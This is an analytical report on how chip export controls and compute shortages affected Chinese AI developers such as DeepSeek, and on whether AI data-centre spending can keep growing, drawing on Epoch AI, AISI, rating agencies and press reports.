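Developers who could not get enough compute offer another way to judge how much it matters. US export controls have kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies since 2022, and few universities could ever afford them in large numbers. If compute drives progress, both groups should have fallen behind. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute, though, because these developers also differ from US companies in money, staff, data and aims.

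### The rules on selling chips to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned sales to China of chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. The ban covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did the arithmetic for training as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the rate. In October 2023 the department stopped considering link speed and banned the H800 too.

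| Date | Change | Best Nvidia AI chip open to Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the A100 and H100 | H800, from 2023 |
| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | H20, with about 15% of the H100's speed |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None of similar power |
| July 2025 | US promises H20 licences | H20 |
| January 2026 | US considers H200 sales case by case | H200, if both governments agree |

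The US also restricted China's access to the machines used to make advanced chips and, from December 2024, to the fast memory that goes into those chips. These restrictions held back Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Chinese officials also limited supply in 2025 by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the US had allowed its sale again.

The shortage came in stages. For part of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip almost as good as the H100, and they kept using those chips after the ban.

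### How DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its best-known early model on these H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. The report gives this account of the cost:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
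| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip would have averaged 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is similar to the rates other developers achieve.

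The dollar figure is much less than the cost of developing V3. The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $83 million to buy at 2026 asking prices for servers of that generation. The total also excludes all earlier research and experiments. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, the full computing bill was about $56 million.

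### What the efficiency measures did

Like gpt-oss-20b, V3 is a mixture of experts, with only 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters active for any one token. A small part of the network scores the experts and sends each token to eight of them. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chips that hold it fall behind and the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training error, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead lowered an expert's score slightly when it was overloaded and raised it slightly when it was underused.

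The tokens then have to travel between chips, and in V3 this took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that does both at once, which could at most double the training speed. But 20 of each chip's 132 processing units had to handle the traffic instead of doing arithmetic.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. Such short numbers cause rounding errors, especially when a few values are much larger than the rest. To limit these errors, the engineers scaled small groups of numbers separately and regularly moved partial sums to more precise storage. In trial runs on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the level reached with 16-bit training.

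Only some of this work was clearly a response to the export controls. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a method that splits each layer of the network between chips and relies on the fast links that the H800 lacked. But traffic between servers would have been just as slow with H100s, and 8-bit arithmetic saves money for any developer.

V3 was also only slightly ahead of the general trend in efficiency. Its March 2025 version scored 10.7 points more on the ECI than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with a sixth of the training compute. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, the rate among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, gaining those points through compute alone would have taken 22 times as much. Combined with the smaller training run, that is a 136-fold gain in efficiency in two years, or about 12-fold a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10-fold for the whole industry. A shortage of chips may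 have pushed DeepSeek to work on efficiency, but this comparison gives little sign that it progressed faster than others.

### Chips rather than money

In a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything at the time. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Chinese developers thus had fewer chips and, by his estimate, needed four times as much compute for the same result.

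Leaked minutes of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in May 2026 give a more recent account. DeepSeek has not confirmed that they are authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* mentions reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests that at least some of the document is real. Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to blame any weakness on a shortage that more money could help fix.

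Liang again named compute, not talent, as the main gap with the US. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, he said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing capacity of the leading US companies and had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips.

These two figures don't fit together well. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is 85 times 20,000, not 20 times. Perhaps the twentieth refers only to training compute, or to a smaller competitor. At 40% of peak speed, 20,000 H100s could repeat V3's pretraining in five days, but a run as large as Grok 4's would take them two years, compared with nine days using all of OpenAI's compute.

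Huawei's chips do not yet close the gap. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports Liang's estimate that one Nvidia chip does the work of four Huawei Ascend 950s, though he didn't say for which task. He thought a model with 800 billion active parameters would need about 200,000 Huawei chips. Huawei had allocated 16,000 to DeepSeek, 8% of that number, and did not plan to release the version designed for training until the last quarter of 2026.

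### Chinese models improved while their training compute barely grew

Epoch AI's database shows how the shortage affected the size of training runs. The scores below come from Epoch's comparison of US and Chinese models, except for Kimi K2.5's, which comes from a later edition. In that edition, the three Chinese models listed just above Kimi K2.5 score about half a point higher than in the earlier one.

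| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
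| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

From V3 to Kimi K2.5, the best score in the Chinese rows rose by almost 12 points in ten months, while training compute grew only 1.7-fold. At the Llama rate, the extra compute accounts for about 2 of those points. Learning to reason at length probably accounts for about 6 more, judging by other models' gains when developers added it. The rest must have come from better data, better methods or other companies' models. Epoch AI may have left out some of the compute used for reinforcement learning, so compute could have grown more than 1.7-fold.

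Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it with about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Grok 3 used a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek V3 and scored only about two points higher, so having more chips did not guarantee a much better model. But in Epoch AI's record, no Chinese model has held the top score at any time since 2023.

### How many months behind

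Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Its newest figures, for 2026, compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison indirectly measures China's position. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January at four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis.

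Four months may be too low. The same analysis puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, which the frontier would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The estimates probably differ because new models appear at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag looks shorter when counted from the nearest frontier model above the follower's score, and longer when counted from the nearest one below. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and eight months after GPT-5 (150.0). The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each group and compare the lines.

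In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking skills only. On 70 short tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed somewhat.

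That improvement may not last. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking skills that the best closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models in later tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
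|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the frontier, 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight with closed models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Two open-weight models, hacking only, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Chinese models with the frontier, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Liang, in the leaked minutes | DeepSeek with leading US companies | 12–18 months |

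The CAISI figure comes from an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One reader objected that CAISI had used tests that outsiders cannot run. Private tests make it harder for developers to train for the questions, but nobody else can check the result. Liang's figure varies between reports. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives Liang's estimate for China's whole AI industry as 6 to 18 months.

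Some measures show almost no gap between the best US and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance difference of just 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). This figure means little if the test is close to saturation.

### What else could explain the Chinese results

DeepSeek had more chips than the export rules suggest. Liang began buying them before the first ban, according to Fortune (2025), and High-Flyer owned 10,000 A100s by the time it took effect. ChinaTalk cites a guess by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. That could fit the 20,000 equivalents in the leaked minutes if many of the 50,000 were slow H20s.

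Some chips reached China illegally. In the minutes reported by ChinaTalk, Liang says that DeepSeek needs Huawei's products less than bigger companies do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in data centres abroad, since the controls apply mainly to shipments of chips, not to their use over the internet. Because of both practices, compute was less scarce than the rules were meant to make it, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a developer can manage with little of it.

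Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of US models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on only 1.5 million examples, so a collection of that size could matter a great deal in post-training. The US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions over the practice. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls, and it has not shown how much the exchanges improved their models.

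If distillation was important, the short lag is partly a result of US compute. A distilled model should do worse on skills that the original model rarely shows to outsiders, and The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Differences in training data or in the developers' priorities could also explain those results.

China also had disadvantages that more chips alone would not have removed. In the question-and-answer session that Momentum Works translated from a recording of the meeting, Liang says that too many Chinese companies are training their own large models, whereas the US concentrates its resources in about three. He also says that Chinese developers began paying for high-quality labelled data only about six months earlier, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers now work on such data.

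### What universities could still do

Universities were short of compute even without a ban. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, when neural networks unexpectedly began to outperform other methods, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at major AI conferences relative to other universities. The paper uses text analysis to argue that access to compute caused this gap. But rich institutions also pay better salaries and attract more students, which would produce a similar pattern.

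In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams made up only of academics had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on the large general-purpose models that others build on. They worried that fewer independent researchers would be able to examine influential models. The decline coincided with high compute needs, but their data don't show that one caused the other.

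Academics could still train more than many of them assumed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured how long it would take to reproduce well-known models on typical university hardware. EleutherAI had trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found faster ways to run the training, so that four GPUs could do it in 18 days with the same training settings. This reduced the total from 192 GPU-days to 72.

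This helps research on small models, but it does not make training a frontier model feasible. Pythia-1B took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. At the same speed, the four GPUs would need more than 90 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Public computers for researchers

Governments have begun to provide compute to academics. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, giving researchers time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds. By September 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 teams, and the foundation was looking for an organisation to run the NAIRR permanently. The task force that designed the NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress has not provided money on that scale.

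In 2025 the UK opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The whole machine could train DeepSeek-V3 in about 18 days at 40% of peak speed. Public computers are large enough for some large training runs, but only if their managers give one project most of the machine. Managers usually divide it among many small projects, which helps more researchers but leaves the largest experiments to companies.

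Some of the teams in these schemes would have found compute elsewhere, so counts of teams and projects do not measure how much extra research the schemes produce. A better test would be to compare researchers who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it, based on what they published over the next few years.

### What scarcity changed

More compute probably helped US companies reach new capabilities first, but the export controls did not create their lead. OpenAI released GPT-3 more than two years before the first ban. The controls may have kept Chinese developers from closing the gap, but nobody can say how many months smaller it would be if those developers had been able to buy chips freely.

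Scarcity had a clearer effect on the choice of research. Liang told investors that Chinese developers are better at lowering costs because US ones don't have to be. AISI's tests fit this claim. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro achieved less and its price may include a smaller profit. Liang also said that exploring ideas for new ways of learning takes few chips, so a shortage limits that work much less than it limits large training runs.

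Chinese companies and universities could learn which approaches were worth trying by studying models that others had already built. If every developer had had as little compute as DeepSeek, nobody would have run the large experiments, and these companies and universities would have had to find that out themselves. The lag of several months may therefore understate how far behind AI as a whole would be in that case.

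## Whether spending on compute can keep growing

Shortages of compute have so far held back Chinese companies and universities much more than the leading US developers. That would change if spending on new chips and data centres stopped growing. The largest cloud companies will probably increase their capital spending again in 2027, because they have already signed contracts for much of it, but probably by a smaller percentage than in 2026. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing fourfold a year, which cannot last far into the 2030s unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

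### Revenue, contracts and technical limits

Customers are still buying more AI and cloud services. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's cloud business grew 37% in its latest quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that none of 180 surveyed technology executives at large US companies planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, but they answered between May and July, before markets turned against AI companies.

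Contracts also support further growth. According to the credit rating agency Moody's, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026 that mostly do not count as debt. About $1 trillion of that was for data centre leases that had not yet begun. These figures come from *Moody's* (2026), an article in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

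Signed contracts are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests, because many depend on the same few customers. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion. If most of that revenue is still to come, nearly half of Oracle's total depends on a company that loses billions of dollars a year. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, adds that suppliers finance some of their own customers. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips.

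Physical limits would probably not stop growth before about 2030. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review written by independent experts for governments, finds that continued exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around then. It cites forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. It also calculates that compute would grow about 3,000-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year. Over five years, a 125-fold increase is only 2.6-fold a year, so the forecast allows for a considerable slowdown.

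*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older Epoch AI analysis, gave a higher estimate of chip supply. It estimated that manufacturers could make enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the bottom of that range in late 2028 and the central estimate in early 2030.

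Even if larger training runs are technically feasible, companies may not be willing to pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the compute for a next-generation run will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue is lower than expected.

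### How long developers can outgrow the rest of the industry

The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world has added chips, so their share of the total has grown. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the share others still use, which it calls headroom, could run out within a few years.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total, the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, and both kept growing at OpenAI's pace. After t years they would have

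share of world compute = 20% × (4/3)^t

This share doubles in just under two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. Growth would have to slow before then, because Google, Meta and thousands of smaller users also want chips.

The result depends heavily on how fast the world total grows. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Epoch AI reports that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate continues, the total's growth will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

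| Yearly growth of the world total | Time for the developers' share to double | Time to go from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 3.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 3× (Epoch AI's example) | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.5× | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

Epoch AI warns that it has too little data to treat any of these rates as a stable trend, but the two developers' plans suggest that their share is still rising. OpenAI expected its data centre power to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing capacity would grow faster.

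Once the developers' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. To keep that total growing fourfold a year, companies would have to add about four times as much capacity each year as the year before. Better chips would supply part of the increase. Epoch AI assumes that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, though it estimated 49% for 2023 to 2025. At those rates, capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold (4 / 1.49) to 3.1-fold (4 / 1.3) a year.

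At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so AI would need 7% to 9% of it by 2029. Epoch AI concludes that spending can grow this fast only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

This argument is strong evidence that growth will eventually reach a limit, but weak evidence of when. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research compute, so the developer could delay the limit by making those runs much larger without any new chips, though it would have to run fewer experiments.

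### Bigger projects take longer

Developers may also slow down because each step in spending takes longer than the last. In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Ho argue that investors will pay for compute in smaller steps rather than fund a thousandfold increase all at once. After each step, they will wait to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Larger projects also take longer to get from planning to product release.

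| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory expanded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

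Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If three successive tenfold steps took one, two and three years, a thousandfold increase would take six years, rather than three at one year per step. They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. They are less sure of the size of the effect than of its direction. Elsewhere in the essay they put the added wait at eight months and consider four months plausible.

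OpenAI's spending has since sped up. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Developers also agreed to new spending before seeing the returns from earlier spending. Anthropic, for example, signed contracts that run into the 2030s. Edelman and Ho's argument may still apply to future spending, because investors began demanding evidence of returns in the autumn of 2026.

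Construction has been fairly quick so far. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of building to a gigawatt of power. The true times may be somewhat longer, because some of the dates were projections and Epoch AI records the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each stage. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Longer waits should slow this growth, but there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

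### Memory, power and local opposition

Memory supply and grid connections limit how much compute a bigger budget can buy in the next two years. According to Moody's findings, summarised in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), buyers have booked almost all of the memory for AI systems due to be made in 2027 and 2028. Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, so several US projects plan to generate their own power. Moody's expects US construction to be slower and more expensive than companies had planned.

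Buyers can remove some of these limits by spending more, if they act early enough. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that generating equipment makes up about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying double for it would raise the cost of the whole project by only 7%. For 100 gigawatts of generation, that might mean paying $200 billion instead of $100 billion. The extra $100 billion would equal about 20 years of turbine makers' current capital spending, which would give them a strong reason to build more factories. A shortage of workers may be harder to solve, according to the article.

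Higher prices increase supply more slowly when a new factory takes years to build. Until a memory manufacturer opens one, a cloud company that pays more mostly gets memory that another buyer would have bought. This can make that company's compute grow faster without speeding up growth in the world's total.

Growth in spending also depends on where data centers can be built. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. The US and China can supply 30 gigawatts more easily, so opposition in a few American states could affect the whole industry. Local opponents blocked or delayed roughly $200 billion worth of projects in the first half of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by The Business Times.

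The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections increased investors' concern about new restrictions. Fitch, another rating agency, thinks stricter rules in Texas, Georgia and Ohio could delay projects. Those states have more than half of the planned US capacity, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German stock market site aktiencheck.de. The site took Fitch's findings from a news summary and did not check the original report.

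### Spending overtook the cash to pay for it

For most of the boom, the big cloud companies could pay for data centres with the cash their businesses brought in. That had changed by the third quarter of 2026, when Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $202 billion on capital expenditure, 108% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in The Tribune (2026).

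PYMNTS, which also counts Oracle, puts the five companies' capital spending in their latest quarters at $230.4 billion. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, was minus $9 billion. Its shares fell by as much as 13% after it published its results, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled.

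A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, but the company's cash falls when it pays for the chip. Fast growth therefore uses up cash even if every chip eventually earns a profit, and investors mainly want to know whether the chips will earn one.

The Business Times compares the AI revenue that Microsoft and Amazon disclose, $60 billion to $70 billion a year, with their combined capital spending of around $400 billion in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the equipment will be used for several years and much of it is not yet running. But if the assets last five years, the 2026 purchases alone cost about $80 billion a year, before electricity and staff. AI revenue would still have to grow a great deal to cover all these costs.

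### Who is borrowing, and at what price

The large companies have borrowed to fill the gap. According to the Fitch figures, the five hyperscalers sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year up to 2024, about $108 billion in 2025 and about $277 billion in 2026 by 11 November. These totals exclude some borrowing, such as the $27 billion Meta arranged for a data centre in Louisiana through a separate company with the lender Blue Owl Capital.

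Lenders now want more interest. In early November, Meta sold bonds due in 2056 and had to pay 2.2 percentage points more than the US government, about 0.9 points more than on a similar bond in April. But Fitch still describes the extra interest on corporate bonds as low by historical standards, and Moody's thinks most of the big companies can handle more debt.

Neoclouds are in a much worse position. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% in late November, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn at the current price if CoreWeave repaid everything. A higher yield doesn't change CoreWeave's payments on those bonds, but the company would probably have to offer a similar return to borrow more.

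Higher interest rates would raise the cost of compute. Suppose a neocloud borrows $68,000, roughly the asking price per chip for a new Blackwell Ultra server, and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. At 8% interest, the repayments come to $1.94 for each hour of the five years. At 18%, they come to $2.48, or 28% more. A hyperscaler that borrows at far lower rates can buy the same chip and undercut the neocloud.

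The yearly cost of insuring debt against default also rose over three months, by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 for Oracle, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt therefore cost $557,000 a year more than it had three months earlier.

OpenAI's flat revenue gave investors another reason to worry. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, who largely blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails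 internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is about $190 billion a year, or nearly four times its current revenue. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it does not face an immediate crisis. But it needs revenue to start growing quickly again or investors to keep providing money.

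Suppliers would also suffer if it got neither. CoreWeave's shares fell about 7% and Oracle's almost 5% in the first overnight trading after the report, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Microsoft has a broader business but still earned about 11% of its revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter.

Investors still support some AI companies. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offering price within days of its November listing, but by 3 December they had risen to 45% above it.

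### What analysts expect in 2027

Most forecasters still expect higher spending in 2027. Their totals differ mainly because they cover different companies.

| Source of forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Five US hyperscalers and CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Market consensus, cited by Fitch | Five US hyperscalers | $772 billion | $1.13 trillion |
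| JPMorgan | All AI capex | Just over half the 2027 figure | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | Five US and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

TrendForce, a market research firm, had recently raised its forecast of growth in hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reported in November that Wall Street analysts were cutting their forecasts while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. Spending forecasts can fall even when demand is strong, because a cloud company can have plenty of customers and still be unable to borrow cheaply enough to serve more.

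Jefferies was more pessimistic, arguing in November that the spending cycle "may have peaked, or at least commenced a mid-cycle correction", because investors seemed increasingly reluctant to fund it. It thought the four largest companies might spend less in 2027 than analysts' average forecast of $1.04 trillion. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months.

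Nomura, a Japanese bank, sees a 75% chance that the spending race continues, because each company fears falling behind. Morgan Stanley expects US capital spending to be higher in 2027 than in 2026, even if finance, power or regulation delays some of it. Fitch expects AI capital spending to peak in 2027 and companies to reconsider it in 2028 and 2029, while JPMorgan expects it to level off after 2027. Banks can earn fees from AI companies' bonds and shares. None of these forecasts comes with a track record that would help readers judge its reliability.

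The optimistic forecasts also imply slower growth in compute. The market consensus is that capex at the five hyperscalers will grow 46% in 2027, compared with about 70% a year in the period Epoch AI studied. The table shows several rates of capex growth multiplied by the 1.3- to 1.49-fold yearly increase in compute per dollar.

| Capex | Growth in capex | Growth in newly added computing capacity |
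|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.08× | 2.7–3.1× |
| Epoch AI's trend | 1.7× | 2.2–2.5× |
| Market consensus for 2027 | 1.46× | 1.9–2.2× |
| No growth, as JPMorgan expects after 2027 | 1× | 1.3–1.5× |

These rough estimates suggest that the growth of compute will slow even without a crash. They could be too high if shortages of memory and power leave companies with less computing for the same money. Debt makes a slowdown more dangerous. According to The Business Times, companies borrowed on the assumption that AI spending would keep accelerating, but their interest and lease payments are fixed.

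### Why a fall in spending would act late

If companies cut their spending, AI developers would still have the chips that already exist. If the world has been adding 2.5 times as much computing capacity each year as the year before, the latest year's additions make up 60% of everything installed. If capital spending then stays flat and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the next year's additions equal 84% of the existing total. World compute would grow 1.84-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold. If capital spending fell by half, world compute would still grow 1.42-fold.

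The example leaves out retired chips. According to The Business Times, a chip may be profitable for only two to five years, so a long slump would eventually shrink the useful stock. But owners would keep many chips running even if rents were too low to repay the purchase price, as they do in other gluts.

Existing orders would further delay the effect of spending cuts. The Straits Times reports that companies planned the data centres opening in 2027 two or three years in advance. They have also reserved memory for 2027 and 2028 and signed leases that have not yet started. Companies could cancel some of these commitments, but they would often have to pay a penalty or abandon a half-finished building. If boards decided in early 2027 to cut spending, most of the lost capacity would be what developers had expected to use in 2028 or later.

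Compute can also move from companies that fail to companies that survive, as railways and fibre-optic networks did. Telecommunications companies put about $500 billion into networks in the late 1990s, yet by 2001 only a few per cent of the fibre in the US was in use. Dozens of these companies collapsed, but the cables later carried much of the internet's traffic. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, so a new owner would have to start using them within months. That seems feasible while customers are waiting for capacity. Anthropic took over most of xAI's older data centre capacity within weeks, and Nvidia has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

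A loss of investor confidence could affect individual developers much sooner. They pay for compute every month, and those that lose money depend on investors for part of the bill. Moody's expects that this would mainly hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers that rely on outside finance. If OpenAI had to give up capacity, rental prices would probably fall, and Google, Anthropic or a Chinese company could use the chips. The AI industry as a whole would lose less than OpenAI, although splitting a large cluster among many users would make the largest training runs harder.

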